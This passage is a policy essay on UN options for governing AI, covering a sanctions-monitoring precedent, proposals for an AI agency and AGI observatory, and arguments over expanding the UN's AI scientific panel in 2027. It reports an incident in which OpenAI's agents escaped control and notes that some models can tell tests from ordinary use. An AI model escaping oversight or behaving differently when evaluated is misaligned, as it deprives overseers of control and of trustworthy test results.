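Some governments have responded to a veto by setting up a body outside the UN. In 2024, Russia's veto ended the Security Council's expert panel on North Korea sanctions, which had reported since 2010. Eleven states replaced it with the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2025) lists the members as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

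The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says its purpose is to continue the panel's work. The Assembly could probably have created a successor too, since collecting public and volunteered information about sanctions is well within its powers. The American ambassador to the UN said in April 2024 that governments were considering options inside and outside the organisation.

The eleven allies likely had several reasons for working outside the UN. They could begin as soon as they agreed among themselves, while an Assembly body would have needed a majority vote for its mandate and a two-thirds vote for its budget, in a year when the UN was already short of cash. They would also have had to accept staff from a wide range of countries, which would have made it harder to share intelligence. The old panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, and in 2018 the United States accused Russia of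 getting it to change a report.

Their 29-page first report came out in May 2025, fourteen months after the veto. According to Associated Press' *US and allies accuse North Korea and Russia*, its main accusation was that military cooperation between the two countries had helped Russia increase its missile strikes on Ukrainian cities. A report on North Korea's hackers and IT workers followed later that year. A UN panel with a Russian member would have found it very hard to agree on the first report.

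The team has less legitimacy than the old panel. Its members are the United States and ten of its allies, none of them in Africa or Latin America. North Korea calls the team "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, as Daily Maverick reported in January 2026, but it rejected the old panel's findings too, so its opinion is weak evidence. The lost legitimacy matters more among governments that have no strong view. Because the Security Council had urged all states to cooperate with the panel, an official in Malaysia or Tanzania could answer its letters without appearing to take sides, whereas a letter from eleven Western-aligned governments is easier to ignore.

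A similar coalition for AI would lack the North Korea team's main advantage, which is having the United States, with its satellites and intelligence agencies, as a founding member. The United States is the government most opposed to international oversight of AI, and much of the evidence is on its territory. Britain, France, Japan and others could pool their testing expertise without it, but they would still have to ask American companies for access. An Assembly body would have the same problem, though it could ask on behalf of a wider membership.

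### The agency that the UN's advisers postponed

Before the AI panel existed, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence considered an AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office at the UN, but not such an agency. The body wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation.

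They also doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was a good model for AI. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of the equipment. AI has far more uses, and companies as well as states develop its most powerful forms. The original nuclear bargain offered countries help with peaceful uses in return for a promise not to build weapons. Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide, while weapons based on AI may be cheap and easy to hide.

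But the members did not rule out an agency for good. They suggested three developments that might justify one:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence"

Such an agency could set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance with international obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The members also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. As a first step, they proposed that experts monitor for such threats and that the scientific panel commission research on the question.

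The Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue within a year, although the Dialogue meets once a year instead of the two times the advisers had wanted. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does much of the work they had planned for an AI office. Progress on the global fund was much slower, and in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still appealing for $3 billion to start it. In Resolution 79/325, the Assembly did not ask the panel to watch for any of the three developments.

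The first one has arguably now happened. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, its brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents. According to the brief, researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this incident, outside a laboratory. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

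The advisers wrote of the "prospect" of uncontrollable systems, which is a low threshold. People did stop the agents and trace them to OpenAI, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. But it found that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control agents today. Crossing the threshold has no automatic effect, because governments would still have to decide that they wanted an agency.

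### The report to the Assembly's former presidents

A more ambitious plan came from the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. It is not a UN organ and cannot bind the Assembly. It convened experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, chaired the expert group, which included Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the AI panel, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the expert group's report in May 2025 and said the group had submitted it to the Assembly's president.

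The experts wanted a special session of the Assembly to consider four proposals. One was a framework convention, a treaty that sets general goals and leaves detailed rules to later protocols, as governments did for climate change. By early December 2026, the session had not taken place and none of the four existed. The table draws on a briefing that Glenn gave the former presidents in May 2026 (Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*).

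| Proposal | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AGI observatory | Track research and warn governments early | Not created, though the AI panel does part of the work |
| Certification system | Check that AGI is secure, controlled and not deceptive | Not created |
| Framework convention | Set common goals, manage risks and share benefits | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, was working on a draft treaty |
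| Study of a UN agency | Find out whether an agency is feasible | Glenn suggested a resolution to have willing states start one |

The certification system would be the hardest to deliver. Its managers would need access to unreleased models and a reliable test for deception, and the AI panel has found that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. A feasibility study, by contrast, needs only a few staff and a majority vote. The Assembly could have commissioned one at any time since the report appeared, so the lack of progress seems due more to a lack of political interest than to any legal or technical obstacle.

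In the same briefing, Glenn relayed Bengio's account that the AI panel had no working group on AGI. Bengio said most members worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and some resisted discussing loss of control, which they considered hypothetical. Four months later, the panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. A real incident evidently changed the panel's priorities more than the former presidents' report had.

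### The case for expanding the AI panel in 2027

Governments will soon have a natural opportunity to reconsider the panel's mandate. The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The review of the Global Digital Compact follows in September and will draw on what governments agree at the Dialogue.

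The Assembly could avoid most of the delay of setting up a new body by giving the existing panel new tasks instead. Setting up the panel took about a year and a half. The panel also has broad political support, since China, Russia and most of Europe voted to appoint its members. The advisory body wrote that the panel "could be evolved to match emerging needs".

Climate change offers an encouraging precedent, because a scientific panel with no power over states helped produce a treaty less than two years after its first assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published that assessment in 1990, the Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and governments were signing the framework convention by June 1992. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which added some.

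A modest expansion would probably be enough for 2027. The Assembly could let the panel receive unpublished test results and incident reports from anyone willing to send them. It could ask the panel to propose a common definition of an AI incident and to report every year on whether the developments listed in 2024 have occurred. It could commission the agency study, with a deadline. None of this would require companies to disclose anything, but it would give a future agency data, definitions and methods to start from, as the seismologists' work did for the test ban.

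### The case against

The United States already regards the panel as an overreach, and any expansion of its mandate would confirm that view. American officials could discourage companies from sending test results, and scientists at those companies might leave the panel. The panel could then have a wider mandate but less information. This is a strong reason not to turn it into an investigative body. Bengio fears that even recommendations would politicise the panel's work, and finding a named company careless would do so much faster. States that want investigators should create a separate body, which could use the panel's science without risking the panel's access to information.

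The other powers are also forming AI groups outside the UN. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai. The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by that summer and focuses on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Each group gives its leader a friendlier place than the Assembly to discuss AI, though neither is an inspectorate. At the first Global Dialogue, the co-chairs found that governments still disagreed about the "institutional forms" of AI governance.

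Given that disagreement, if the co-chairs look for wording that every government can accept, the United States could remove anything about new powers without needing a veto. Sponsors should therefore have a separate resolution ready to put to a vote. Reopening the mandate carries a risk, however, because a majority could narrow it. Secretary-General Guterres, who has promoted the UN's work on AI, also leaves office on 31 December 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that a successor cannot abolish the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly created, but could give it less priority.

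A harder objection is that a weak body can take the place of a strong one. Ministers who want to avoid binding rules can praise the panel, send a delegation to the Dialogue and say that the UN is dealing with AI. The test ban treaty gives this worry some support. As signatories, the United States and China get many of the treaty's benefits, including data from its monitoring network. But because they have not ratified it, they avoid its most intrusive obligation, which is to let inspectors visit their test sites.

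The states that have not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would not necessarily have done so if its monitoring network had never existed. In 1999, American senators who opposed the treaty argued that nobody could verify it, and the working network has since weakened that argument. The seismologists who began planning the network in 1976 waited twenty years for a treaty, but they did not cause the delay. Without their work, the signatories would have had to start designing a network in 1996.

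The danger is greater for AI because the technology changes so quickly that a twenty-year wait would cover many generations of models. Sponsors could make it harder for governments to use the panel as an excuse for delay by setting dates in the 2027 resolution. For example, the agency study could be due in September 2028, with an Assembly vote on opening treaty negotiations by the end of that year. Governments could still vote no, but they would have to do so on the record, with the panel's latest findings available to them.
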